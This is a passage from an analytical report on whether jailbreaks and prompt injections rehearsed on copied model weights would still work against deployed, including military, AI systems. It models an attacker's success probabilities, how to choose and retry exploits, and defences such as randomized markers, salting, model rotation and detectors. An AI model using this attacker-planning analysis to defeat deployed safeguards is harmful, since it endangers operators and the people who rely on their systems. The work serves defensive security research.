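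The program Ollama had the lowest score for both models that showed large differences. Pape and colleagues traced most of the gap to settings that users don't see. Ollama added an extra marker to the start of the text, and by default it applied a repetition penalty, which made tokens the model had already used less likely to appear again. Turning off the penalty raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy by 11.7 points, and removing the extra marker raised it by 7.4. These gains add up to more than the whole gap, so they must partly overlap.

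An attacker who knew that the target ran Ollama could run it too and get the same hidden settings. After the researchers matched the settings, smaller differences remained because the programs round and add numbers differently. Switching off individual optimisations raised or lowered accuracy on a set of 198 difficult science questions by up to 3.5 points.

The choice of program also affected jailbreaks of the DeepSeek model, whose success rate against a standard set of adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 points between programs and was about 52% on one of them. Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted the prompts on every program.

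A range of 8.9 points is a modest problem for an attacker compared with the 56-point change that a system prompt caused in Llama 2. Attackers can install the common programs and test an exploit on all of them. But the study covered only programs that people run on their own machines, and a developer's internal serving software may differ from all of them. The study also reports averages over many prompts, so a particular exploit might work on one program and fail on another.

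### Numerical precision

Operators often quantize a model, storing its weights at lower precision. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) tested how quantization affects security by putting a secret key in each model's system prompt and telling the model to keep it confidential. They made 1,000 attempts to extract the key from each version of each model, using 16 types of attack and system prompts drawn from 1,000 variations. The table gives some of the success rates for versions from two sources, Ollama and TheBloke.

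| Model and source | 2-bit | 4-bit | 8-bit | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

The number of bits used to store a model's weights is not enough to predict how often an attack will succeed. At 8 bits, attacks extracted the key from Ollama's version of CodeLlama in 14% of attempts and from TheBloke's in 63%, though the two versions were almost equally secure before quantization. Quantization can also make attacks less successful, as 8-bit storage roughly halved the success rate against Llama 3.1.

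These models are old, and the effect on a newer one was smaller. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, sent 300 unsafe requests without any jailbreak to Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025. The model complied with 14.67% of them at its original 16-bit precision, 13.33% at 8 bits and 19.00% at 4 bits. It complied with 13 more requests at 4 bits than at 16 bits, and chance may explain part of the difference.

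Numerical precision is one of the easier differences for an attacker to handle, because there are only a few common formats and the attacker can test an exploit on each. Copying the wrong model can be a worse mistake. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that injections that succeeded 61.3% of the time on one Qwen3 model succeeded 24.7% of the time on a larger model from the same family.

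### Averaging over configurations

An attacker who is unsure of the target's set-up can combine what is known about each possibility. A configuration is one complete set of the parts around the model, such as a particular system prompt, filter and serving program. Operational reliability is then

R = Σ P(c) × p(c)

where P(c) is the chance that the target has configuration *c* and p(c) is the exploit's one-shot success probability in it. The sum runs over every configuration the target might have. The simple model with *m*, the chance that the copy matches the target, is the same formula with only two configurations.

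Suppose there is an 80% chance that the target has a configuration in which the exploit works 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it has a filter that cuts the success rate to 10%. Then

R = (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.20 × 0.10) = 0.76 + 0.02 = 0.78

The planner should expect about a 20% chance that the first use will fail, although the exploit failed only 5% of the time in rehearsal.

The formula can change which exploit an attacker should choose. An exploit that works 85% of the time with or without the filter is a better choice than the one that scored 95% in rehearsal, but an attacker who tested both only on bare weights would pick the second.

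The attacker can estimate p(c) from offline trials, but P(c), like *m*, is a judgement about the target. The attacker's list of configurations may also be incomplete. If there is a 10% chance that the target has an unlisted configuration in which the exploit never works, and the probabilities of the two listed configurations shrink in proportion, reliability falls from 0.78 to 0.70.

Sampling many system prompts, as Evertz and colleagues did, is one way to estimate the average without listing every possibility. The estimate is accurate only if the sampled prompts resemble the target's. A thousand variations on a chatbot's instructions might include nothing like the instructions for a military planning tool.

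### Why retrying rarely helps

An exploit with a reliability of 0.78 faces the same target configuration on a second attempt as on the first. If the target has the filter, both attempts face it, so their failures are correlated. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is therefore lower than the 95% (1 − 0.22²) that independent attempts would give.

In the example, an attacker whose first attempt fails should conclude that the target probably has the filter. The chance that a target has the filter and the attempt fails is 18% (0.20 × 0.90), and the chance that it has no filter and the attempt fails is 4% (0.80 × 0.05). After one failure, the chance that the target has the filter is therefore 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%, up from 20%. The chance that the same exploit works on the next try drops from 78% to 25%.

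| Attempts with the same exploit | At least one success if attempts were independent | At least one success with a fixed configuration | At least one success if the filter always blocks the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| 2 | 95% | 84% | 80% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 80% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 93% | 80% |

The last column is probably closer to reality for many filters, because a filter with no randomness gives the same result for the same input every time. Retrying then cannot raise the chance of success above 80%. The coding test on Fable 5.1 is consistent with correlated failures, since repeated attempts broke far fewer scenarios than they would have if every attempt had an equal chance of success.

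After a failed attempt, trying a different exploit helps more than repeating the first. Suppose a second exploit works 95% of the time on a system with the filter and 10% of the time on one without it. Using it after the first one fails brings the chance of at least one success to about 95%, which is what independent attempts would have given. To prepare such an exploit, the attacker would need to know about the filter in advance, and the operation would have to allow a second attempt.

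Correlation also matters to the planner of a larger operation. If ten command posts run the same system, an exploit with a reliability of 0.78 will more likely succeed at nearly all of them or hardly any than at about eight.

### Default settings and customised systems

The further an operator departs from a standard set-up, the more an attacker has to guess. Many people who run open-weight models barely depart from it. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study done with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 computers running Ollama that anyone on the internet could reach. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families by every count the study used. One 4-bit format appeared on 48% of the computers, and 4-bit formats made up 72% of all the formats observed.

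SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how a popular compressed model handles certain text could affect a large share of these computers at once. An attacker who downloads the most common models in the most common format has a good chance of having a close copy of many target systems. Some of the computers also disclose their system prompts and the features they support. Most of them probably belong to hobbyists and small firms, and a scan would not find an agency's installation of the same software on an isolated network. But if the agency kept the default settings, its configuration would still match that of thousands of public machines.

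Companies that host the same open-weight model can run it at different precision, limit its input to different lengths and surround it with different safety software. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied 29 providers in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1. It measured price, speed and compatibility but did not test exploits, so it shows that the services differ but not how much an exploit's reliability would change.

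An adversary with copied weights has to guess the most about a customised classified system. OpenAI runs its own safety software on the Pentagon's classified networks and won't put its models on "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field. This removes one way for an adversary to get an exact replica, because a captured device might hold the weights, filters and system prompt together.

The weights may differ as well. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that it had built custom Claude Gov models for US national security customers. These models refuse less often when working with classified information and understand intelligence and defence documents better. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the Pentagon was introducing military versions of ChatGPT and Grok for sensitive but unclassified work. An outsider can't easily tell whether a specialised version has its own weights or uses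 the public ones with different software around them.

With the success rates from the earlier example, an exploit has a reliability of about 0.87 if the attacker is 90% sure that the target uses the default set-up. The reliability falls to about 0.36 if the target is customised and the attacker sees only a 30% chance that it matches the tested version, even though the exploit performed equally well in both rehearsals.

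Deployed systems could come to differ even more from copied weights. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data, after first testing how well the models did with unclassified data. Until then, models could read classified material but could not be trained on it. The training would happen in accredited data centres, so the resulting weights would never be on a developer's ordinary servers. An adversary would have to steal them from a classified facility, and with that much access could probably take the system prompt and filters too.

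## How updates make a test result expire

Thieves who got into such a facility and copied the weights, system prompt, filters and settings would have an exact replica of the system as it stood that day. Their test results would still apply on the day of the operation only if the target had not changed since the theft. The last premise of the argument from stolen weights is that the target stays the same during that time.

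Developers usually announce a new model version and give it a new name or number, as Anthropic did when Fable 5.2 replaced Fable 5.1 about ten weeks after the older model's system card appeared. Silent updates are harder to see from outside because the name and version label stay the same. For example, the company hosting a model might switch to a lower-precision copy to save money, or retrain the model slightly to resist a new jailbreak. An operator can also rewrite the system prompt or add a filter without changing the weights. A stolen copy of the model would then still be exact, but the exploit may stop working on the deployed system.

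Operators don't always intend these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Grok on the social network X received a version with a modified system prompt three times in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third.

### How often hosted models change without notice

Companies that sell access to models usually offer endpoints, addresses for sending requests to one named version of a model. Customers expect that version to stay the same, and Chauvin's team tested whether it does. Along with the model's answer, some endpoints return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. These numbers show changes that would not be visible in the text alone.

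Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints at ten providers, asked for one token back and recorded its log probabilities. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, partly because of batching. The researchers therefore compared the average of each 24 checks with the average of the next 24, and flagged a change only when the difference was far larger than that endpoint's normal variation. In laboratory tests on small open-weight models, the method could often detect a single step of extra training.

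They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 a year. (One endpoint-year is one endpoint watched for a year, or two watched for six months each.)

| Provider | Changes per year | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
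| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

OpenAI's result is unlikely to be luck. At the average rate, its endpoints would have changed about six times, and the chance of seeing no change would have been about 0.3%. But OpenAI may still change its endpoints sometimes. By the same reasoning as the zero-failure rule, zero changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year at 95% confidence.

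Whether a model's behavior changes can depend on the provider as well as the model. One of the changes at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, affected OpenAI's GPT-4o, while OpenAI's own endpoints showed no changes. A military customer that gets its models through a cloud company might therefore see changes that the developer's direct customers do not.

The researchers could watch only endpoints that return log probabilities, which were 23% of those they could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. Neither Anthropic nor Google is among the ten providers. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, mostly hosted by companies that did not develop them. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how often the leading closed models change.

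Nobody has confirmed the changes either. When the team asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a retrained model from new hardware or software, and it may miss changes that don't affect the first token.

Even a real change may not break an exploit. In one case at Chutes, the tokens' text changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a minor change to the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. An exploit that works 95% of the time would probably survive many of the changes that a method this sensitive can detect.

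A smaller test with a different method found a higher rate. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) monitored 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint-year, though eight events in three weeks give only a rough estimate. In one case, Together AI had started sending requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different Mistral model twice that size. The company recorded this in its public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have kept using the old name for the new model.

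The same paper describes bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure that made some of Claude's answers worse for weeks in 2025 before the company found them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If an attacker's only attempt had been among those requests, it would have run on a system that neither the attacker nor Anthropic had tested.

### What a new version does to success rates

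Evertz and colleagues repeated their secret-key test on snapshots of OpenAI's models, which are frozen versions with a date in their full names. They made about 1,000 attempts on each snapshot, spread over the same 16 types of attack.

| Model | First snapshot | Second snapshot | Third snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% (November 2023) | 16.11% (January 2024) | |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% (March 2023) | 8.05% (June 2023) | |
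| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% (November 2023) | 2.13% (January 2024) | 2.31% (April 2024) |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% (May 2024) | 0.10% (August 2024) | 0.20% (November 2024) |

The differences for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo could be due to chance, but chance can't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo became more than three times as easy to attack in eleven weeks. GPT-4o became harder to attack, with successes falling from about ten in 1,000 to one in 1,000. Attackers therefore can't assume that each update will make a model safer or their own exploit less reliable.

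These are averages over many attacks, so they don't show what happened to any single one. Some exploits could have worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo in November and failed in January even though the average rose. All of the models are also old, and developers may now handle updates differently.

Snapshots can differ just as much on ordinary tasks. Evertz and colleagues repeated a study that had used a model identified only as "GPT-4" to detect hateful tweets. They tested three OpenAI models that the name could refer to. Two snapshots of GPT-4 caught 82% and 41% of the hateful tweets, and a snapshot of the later GPT-4.1 caught 62%. If a ministry used a language model to screen messages in a similar way, the next version might block a message that the previous one let through.

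An attacker who relies on published success rates may not know which model version was tested. The same team reviewed 72 security and software engineering papers about language models from 2023 and 2024 and found that 53 did not identify their models precisely enough for others to repeat the work. A model with open weights can also change without changing its name. Microsoft gave Phi-3 mini, a small open model, a major update in June 2024 and published test results for both versions. Someone who rehearsed an attack on a copy downloaded in May could have had different weights from an operator who downloaded the model in July.

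### How long a test result lasts

If changes arrive at random at a steady rate of λ a year, the chance that a system goes *t* years without one is

S(t) = exp(−λt)

At the average rate of 0.86 changes a year, this becomes exp(−0.86t). An endpoint then has a 93% chance of being unchanged after 30 days, 81% after 90 days and 42% after a year.

Operational reliability depends on how many of the changes break the exploit, which nobody has measured. If a share *b* of changes reduces the exploit's success rate to zero and the rest have no effect, then

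R = p × exp(−b × 0.86t)

The next table uses an exploit that worked 95% of the time on an exact replica.

| Share of changes that break the exploit | After 30 days | After 90 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89% | 77% | 40% |
| Half | 92% | 85% | 62% |
| One in ten | 94% | 93% | 87% |

Silent updates at this rate would reduce the exploit's reliability by at most about six percentage points for an operation a month away. For an operation a year away, they could reduce it to less than half the measured value. The attacker would not know whether this had happened, because the exploit would still succeed in about 95% of further trials on the old replica.

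None of the endpoints was a military system, and a military operator that has to approve each change might make fewer, so these figures are illustrations rather than forecasts for military systems. The average also combines very different providers. At the rate measured for Fireworks, only 11% of endpoints would go a year unchanged, while nearly all of OpenAI's might. Applying each provider's own rate leaves about 51% of all endpoints unchanged after a year, compared with 42% using the average rate. The one-year figures also go well beyond the data, because the researchers watched the average endpoint for only about 12 weeks.

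The formula also leaves out announced replacements, which don't arrive at random. The attacker's copied weights stop matching the target the day an operator moves to a new model. The old exploit might still work, but Gray Swan's collection of attacks that had worked on several other models almost always failed on Fable 5.1.

### How fast the US military replaces its models

The Pentagon wants to replace models quickly. In a January 2026 strategy memo (Department of War, 2026), the secretary writes that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" and directs its chief AI office to arrange with vendors how to meet the 30-day target for new models. The memo also makes meeting this target a primary criterion for future purchases.

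So far, the department has moved more slowly than that. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached GenAI.mil in April, eight weeks after commercial customers got it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Google's head of public-sector business presented this as fast. Adding a new supplier took longer. Officials said in December 2025 that ChatGPT and Grok would soon join the platform, but neither arrived until 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). In June, Kelley and Konkel had reported an early July launch for ChatGPT in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026). The launch followed months of security testing, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

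A delay of this kind gives attackers time to practise on the public version before the target adopts it. If a developer releases a version every ten weeks and the department adopts each one eight weeks later, attackers get eight weeks to practise. Each version still stays in service for ten weeks, because its replacement is eight weeks late too. Meeting the 30-day goal would cut the practice time to about four weeks.

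The instructions given to the models are even easier to change. By April, GenAI.mil's users had built more than 100,000 AI agents with a tool that creates them from plain-language descriptions. An exploit rehearsed against one of these agents might fail if its owner later reworded the description.

Evidence on isolated and classified networks is thinner and mixed. After the department ordered staff to stop using Anthropic's products, a security contractor's chief executive said in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who use it takes much longer. By the department's own account, most of the classified work had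 moved to other vendors by September, about six months after the order, which supports the faster estimate.

That change came from a contract dispute, so no test on a copy could have predicted it. It might not be permanent, because Vincent reports that a federal judge ruled in August that the department's actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless".

Equipment in the field, such as a drone with a model on board, could keep one version for much longer. If it never connects to the internet, a technician may have to update each unit in person. Copied weights could therefore keep matching the model in use for longest in field equipment. The memo's complaint about old models suggests that some were still in use in January, though it gives no examples.

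But an attacker also finds it harder to learn whether an isolated system has changed. Chauvin's team estimated that checking a public endpoint every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, and the requests look harmless. An attacker outside a closed network can't send those requests and would need a source inside, as Stuxnet's makers reportedly had at Natanz.

### The life of other cyber tools

Military hackers had this problem before language models existed. In Eliason (2019), *An Interview with Paul M. Nakasone*, General Nakasone, who then led US Cyber Command, compared cyber tools with JDAMs, guided bombs that the US Air Force can keep for 5, 10 or 15 years. "Our capabilities rarely last 6 months, let alone 6 years," he said, describing his command's experience without giving data.

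C4ISRNET noted that offensive tools often depend on flaws that an adversary could patch at any moment. The adversary can do this without knowing about the tool. In *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Hall (2017) points out that a routine software update can remove a flaw by accident.

Research on zero-day exploits has found much longer lifespans. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* summarises a 2017 study by the think tank RAND, in which the average exploit had a life expectancy of 6.9 years and the risk for the first 90 days was less than 1%. The sample was small and may have been unusual. Lifespans also varied widely, with a quarter of the flaws lasting less than 18 months and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

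The two accounts may both be right. RAND's researchers mainly studied how long a flaw stayed secret, while Nakasone was talking about how long a tool stayed useful. A tool can fail while its flaw is still secret, for example if the target replaces the machine or the hackers lose access.

Exploits against AI systems are probably closer to Nakasone's tools. A software patch usually changes a small part of a program and leaves most other flaws unchanged. Retraining a model typically changes all of its weights, as Chauvin's team notes, and training on one subject can alter its answers on others. An update unrelated to security can therefore change the success rate of an exploit that the model's developer has never seen.

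Hall's thesis also describes a period after a tool's first use when attackers can use it again. The victim has to notice the attack, find the flaw, write and test a patch, and install it everywhere, which can take days or weeks. An AI operator who notices an exploit may be able to respond sooner by adding a filter or rewording the system prompt, without waiting for new weights. The operator may take longer to notice, though, if the only trace is a strange answer.

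Owners of tools that expire have a reason to use them early, but a planned operation has to wait for its date. The order to carry out Nitro Zeus never came. If the plan had depended on tools with the lifespan Nakasone described, hackers would have had to replace them every few months and test the new ones while they waited.

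## Repeatable systems for users and varied systems for defence

An operator could also change a system deliberately so that what an attacker has learned from a copy no longer applies. But users want the system to be consistent. An analyst who gets different answers to the same question on Monday and Tuesday may trust neither, and software that reads a model's output can stop working if the format changes. This consistency also makes an attacker's offline trials a better guide to how the system will behave during an operation.

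### Hawkes's advice to defenders

Ben Hawkes argues on Isosceles that attackers think about reliability far more than defenders do, and that defenders should take advantage of this. Exploits fail when something unexpected happens, such as when data is not where the attacker assumed. He advises defenders to make unexpected things happen while an exploit runs, then notice the failures and act on them.

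His main examples come from allocators, the software that decides where programs keep their data in memory. Many exploits corrupt data in memory, so they depend on knowing where things are stored. Android's allocator, Scudo, puts data in random places. The allocator in Apple's iOS kernel separates different types of data and changes the arrangement each time a phone starts. A third tool, GWP-ASan, handles a small share of memory requests in a way that makes misuse easier to detect, so even a good exploit is occasionally caught.

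Software makers can also search crash logs for failed exploits. Most suspicious crashes come from faulty hardware or buggy programs, but analysts have recently had some success. Attackers already tend to assume that a crash will expose them, and Hawkes wants defenders to make that true. An organisation that only runs other people's software has fewer options, but it can still make its critical systems behave differently from its ordinary ones, since attackers don't always know how a system is set up until their exploit has worked.

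Hawkes concedes that defences with only a probable benefit are unpopular, because security teams struggle to introduce even measures with demonstrable effects. Randomised memory also does little against flaws in a program's logic, which attackers can often use with nearly 100% reliability. A ministry's AI assistant that will email any file to any address has a comparable flaw, and rewording its system prompt every week would not remove it.

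### The case for repeatability

Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab call reproducibility a bedrock of scientific progress and reject the idea that a little more randomness does no harm in a system that is already random. Their batch-invariant kernels made answers repeatable and also helped in training a model by trial and error. Without them, training failed partway through when the training and serving software produced slightly different numbers and nobody corrected for the difference.

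Repeatable serving also helps an attacker who has an exact replica. At temperature zero, an input that works once will work every time in the same context, so one trial can replace 59. This advantage is small, though, because batching seldom changes how a model behaves, as Kadadekar found with small models. Operators can probably adopt batch-invariant serving without helping attackers much.

Pinned versions, which keep a customer on one dated snapshot of a model, matter more to both sides. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites a finding that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without changes fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, under the same version name. The paper proposes that deployers, the organisations that build products on a model, test every update before adopting it. The deployer first writes a "production contract" of measurable requirements,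 then groups its tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A "compatibility gate" blocks the update if any group misses its threshold. For a coding assistant, the contract might require that more than 95% of database code pass its tests, that all structured output have the right format, and that no code break the security rules.

Chishti and colleagues tried the approach by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Database and login functions stayed stable, but structured output varied, and one model wrote JavaScript where the task called for Python. One function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test of safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect a silent change, though a few runs can't rule out chance. By the zero-failure rule, five passes in a row show only that reliability is at least 55%, at 95% confidence. Showing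 95% reliability on all 25 prompts would take 1,475 runs per update, and the researchers leave open how many runs a deployer needs.

A gate also keeps the old version in service while the deployer tests the new one, so an attacker's copy of the old version stays accurate during that time. But the deployer knows exactly when its system changed and can test the new version against known exploits. A gate works only if the deployer controls the change. If a hosting company alters a model without notice, the deployer can only find out afterwards.

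### Ways to vary an AI system

The parts of a system around the model are the easiest to vary, and an attacker who copies the weights doesn't get them. Many assistants put markers around outside text so that the model can tell it from the operator's instructions, and an attacker who knows the markers can try to imitate them. In *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025), Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues drew a pair of markers at random from a pool of 84 for each request. The 1,200 known attacks they tested had a success rate of 1.83% on GPT-3.5 and 8.17% on Llama 3.

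If a correct guess always defeats the markers, and an attack with a wrong guess still works with probability *q*, then for a pool of *n* pairs

chance that the attack works = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × q

With 84 pairs and *q* at 5%, the chance of success is 6.1%. An attacker who has seen the whole pool gains only about one percentage point, because the draw for the next request is still unknown. But the attacker can rehearse with random draws from the same pool and measure the success rate, just as with temperature, so this kind of randomness lowers *p* without making the attacker's estimate of it wrong.

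A secret change that stays fixed gives users a stable system while the attacker rehearses on a different one. In *Locking it down*, an article from the security firm Sophos, Vörös tested salting, a form of retraining that changes how a model represents refusals internally. He started with 300 jailbreaks that worked on Llama 2 and 300 that worked on Vicuna, both small models from 2023. On Llama 2, about 40% to 60% still worked after ordinary retraining or a change of system prompt. After salting, 2.75% worked on Llama 2 and 1.35% on Vicuna, and scores on a general knowledge test did not measurably change.

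Few published experiments come closer than Vörös's to simulating an attacker who rehearses on public weights and then faces a privately modified model. Vörös tested only one type of attack and did not test attackers who adapted to the salting. The method protects only against attacks rehearsed on other copies of the model, since someone who steals the salted weights can rehearse on those.

An operator can also run more than one model. The department's agreements with eight companies make this possible on classified networks, although ExecutiveGov reports that the department's stated reason for them is to avoid dependence on one vendor. An operator with two models could send each request to one of them at random.

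| | Works on model 1 | Works on model 2 | Works when the operator picks at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 95% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Exploit B | 10% | 95% | 52.5% |
| Exploit C | 85% | 85% | 85% |

If the operator always used model 1, an attacker who knew this would choose exploit A and succeed 95% of the time. Choosing between the models at random cuts that to 52.5%, but does not change the success rate of exploit C. Random choice helps only if neither model is better against every exploit, since otherwise the operator should always use the better one.

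### Exploits that work across configurations

How much variation helps therefore depends on whether attackers can find exploits like C. Researchers had the same argument about image classifiers years earlier. Several teams proposed altering each picture at random before the classifier saw it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) countered several such defences with attacks prepared to work on average over the random changes.

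Sharad, Truong and colleagues found in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) that randomness helped against attackers who knew the classifier completely but not the defence. A thief who copied a model's weights but does not know the system around them is in much the same position. Attackers who knew both the classifier and the defence defeated all three randomised defences in the study. But more randomness forced those attackers to use more computation or alter the pictures more visibly, which could matter to an attacker who has to keep changes small.

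Malware detectors that rotate among several models had similar trouble. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) presents new attack strategies that raised the evasion rate by up to 50% over earlier ones. It also describes ways for an attacker to learn how such a defence works by probing it.

Between 40% and 60% of jailbreaks survived ordinary changes to Llama 2, which suggests that exploits like C are fairly common for language models, at least old ones. An attacker with a copy of the model could test candidate jailbreaks under many system prompts and keep the ones that still work. Very few would still work against salting.

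Secrecy has a mixed record too. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that were adapted to each of 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. One defence relied on a hidden check, and keeping the details of that check from attackers lowered their success rate from 95% to 76%. But these attackers could search for a working attack against the defended system itself, which an attacker outside a classified network can't do. Nobody appears to have published a test of the case planners care about, in which attackers have the model's weights, know that the system around the model varies, prepare for that, and then get one attempt.

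### The costs of variation

Studies that have measured the effect on ordinary answers mostly find it small. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that adds punctuation to a user's message at points set by a fixed rule, which disrupts many jailbreaks. Across 33 open-weight models, the average score for answers to harmless questions fell from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10. The questions were short and stood alone, so the result is weak evidence about long documents or computer code, where a stray bracket could change the meaning. The study did not test attackers who know the rule.

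Variation makes faults harder to trace. Chishti and colleagues point out that a change in a hosted model's behaviour could come from new weights, a new safety policy, different serving software or chance. Deliberate variation adds another possible cause. An operator can record each random choice so that engineers can replay a faulty answer, but the records also help an attacker who obtains them. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026) generate fresh markers for every request in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, and they warn that someone with access to the right logs could reproduce them. A fixed secret such as the AlcaTRAz rule would be even more useful to an attacker who stole it, because it stays valid until the operator changes it.

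Certification is probably the largest burden for a military operator. Keeping four variants in service raises the number of test runs per update from 1,475 to 5,900, and an official has to accept the risk of each variant. Frequent replacement also multiplies the work. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its top secret government cloud. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the memo that set the 30-day target for new models also calls for rapid "reciprocity", so that one office can rely on another's security approval. Quick approvals would let operators replace models often enough to invalidate an attacker's tests, but would leave less time to check each new model for faults.

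### Failed attempts as evidence

The closest equivalent to a crash log for an AI system is a record of refused requests, blocked inputs and answers that don't fit the question. An operator who reads it may notice someone trying exploits before one works. The difficulty Hawkes describes with crashes is at least as bad here, because models refuse innocent requests every day.

Automated detectors can shorten the list. Dorzhiev and Liu tried three on 15 attacks and 20 harmless inputs.

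| Detector | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Prompt Guard | 4 of 15 | 0 of 20 |
| ProtectAI | 1 of 15 | 0 of 20 |
| Deepset | 0 of 15 | 6 of 20 |

Zero false alarms in 20 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14%, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure rule. A system that reads 10,000 documents a day could therefore raise up to 1,400 false alarms a day for staff to check. No published study seems to report how often operators who review refusals and odd answers find real attacks among them, so estimates of the detection probability *d* for AI systems are mostly guesses.

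Varying a system can also remove evidence of failed attacks. In one of Dorzhiev and Liu's tests, an attack on a system with a fixed pool of markers failed all 30 times, but the model repeated a marker in 47% of the attempts. None of 30 ordinary requests produced a marker, so an operator who used software to search answers for markers would have had a good sign of a failed attack. When the researchers generated new markers for every request, the attack still failed every time, but the model never repeated a marker.

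## One tested attempt compared with many untested ones

Whether an attacker does better with one tested exploit or many untested ones depends largely on how often the operator notices a failed attempt. Simple probability gives an estimate for each approach, although several of the inputs are guesses.

### The tested exploit

Averaged over the configurations the target might have, the exploit in the earlier example works 78% of the time. At the average rate of silent updates, the target has an 81% chance of staying unchanged for 90 days. If any change breaks the exploit, then

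R = 0.78 × 0.81 ≈ 0.63

The exploit failed in 5% of rehearsals, but its first real use would fail 37% of the time.

The assumption that any change breaks the exploit is pessimistic, since an exploit would probably survive some of the changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected. If only half the changes broke the exploit, *R* would be 0.70, and if one in ten did, it would be 0.76. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that they are unrelated. But operators who add filters may also change their systems often, in which case the two dangers would tend to fall on the same targets and *R* would be a little higher than 0.63.

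Rehearsing an exploit on a stolen model costs little. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect model weights, estimated that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 2,995 trials of 2,000 tokens would cost less than $30. The attacker's main expenses are stealing the model and gathering intelligence about what surrounds it.

### Trying until success or detection

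Each attempt by a black-box attacker can end in three ways. It succeeds with probability *p*. It fails unnoticed with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker is back at the start. Or it fails and alerts the operator, which ends the operation. If *P* is the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds, then

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P

Solving for *P* gives

P = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

If *p* is 0.2, roughly the one-shot rate that Chouldechova and colleagues measured on Llama 2, and one failure in ten alerts the operator, then *P* is 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.71, which is better than the tested exploit's 0.63. If half of all failures alert the operator instead, *P* falls to 0.2 / 0.6, or 0.33.

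The two approaches are equally good when

d = p(1 − R) / (R(1 − p))

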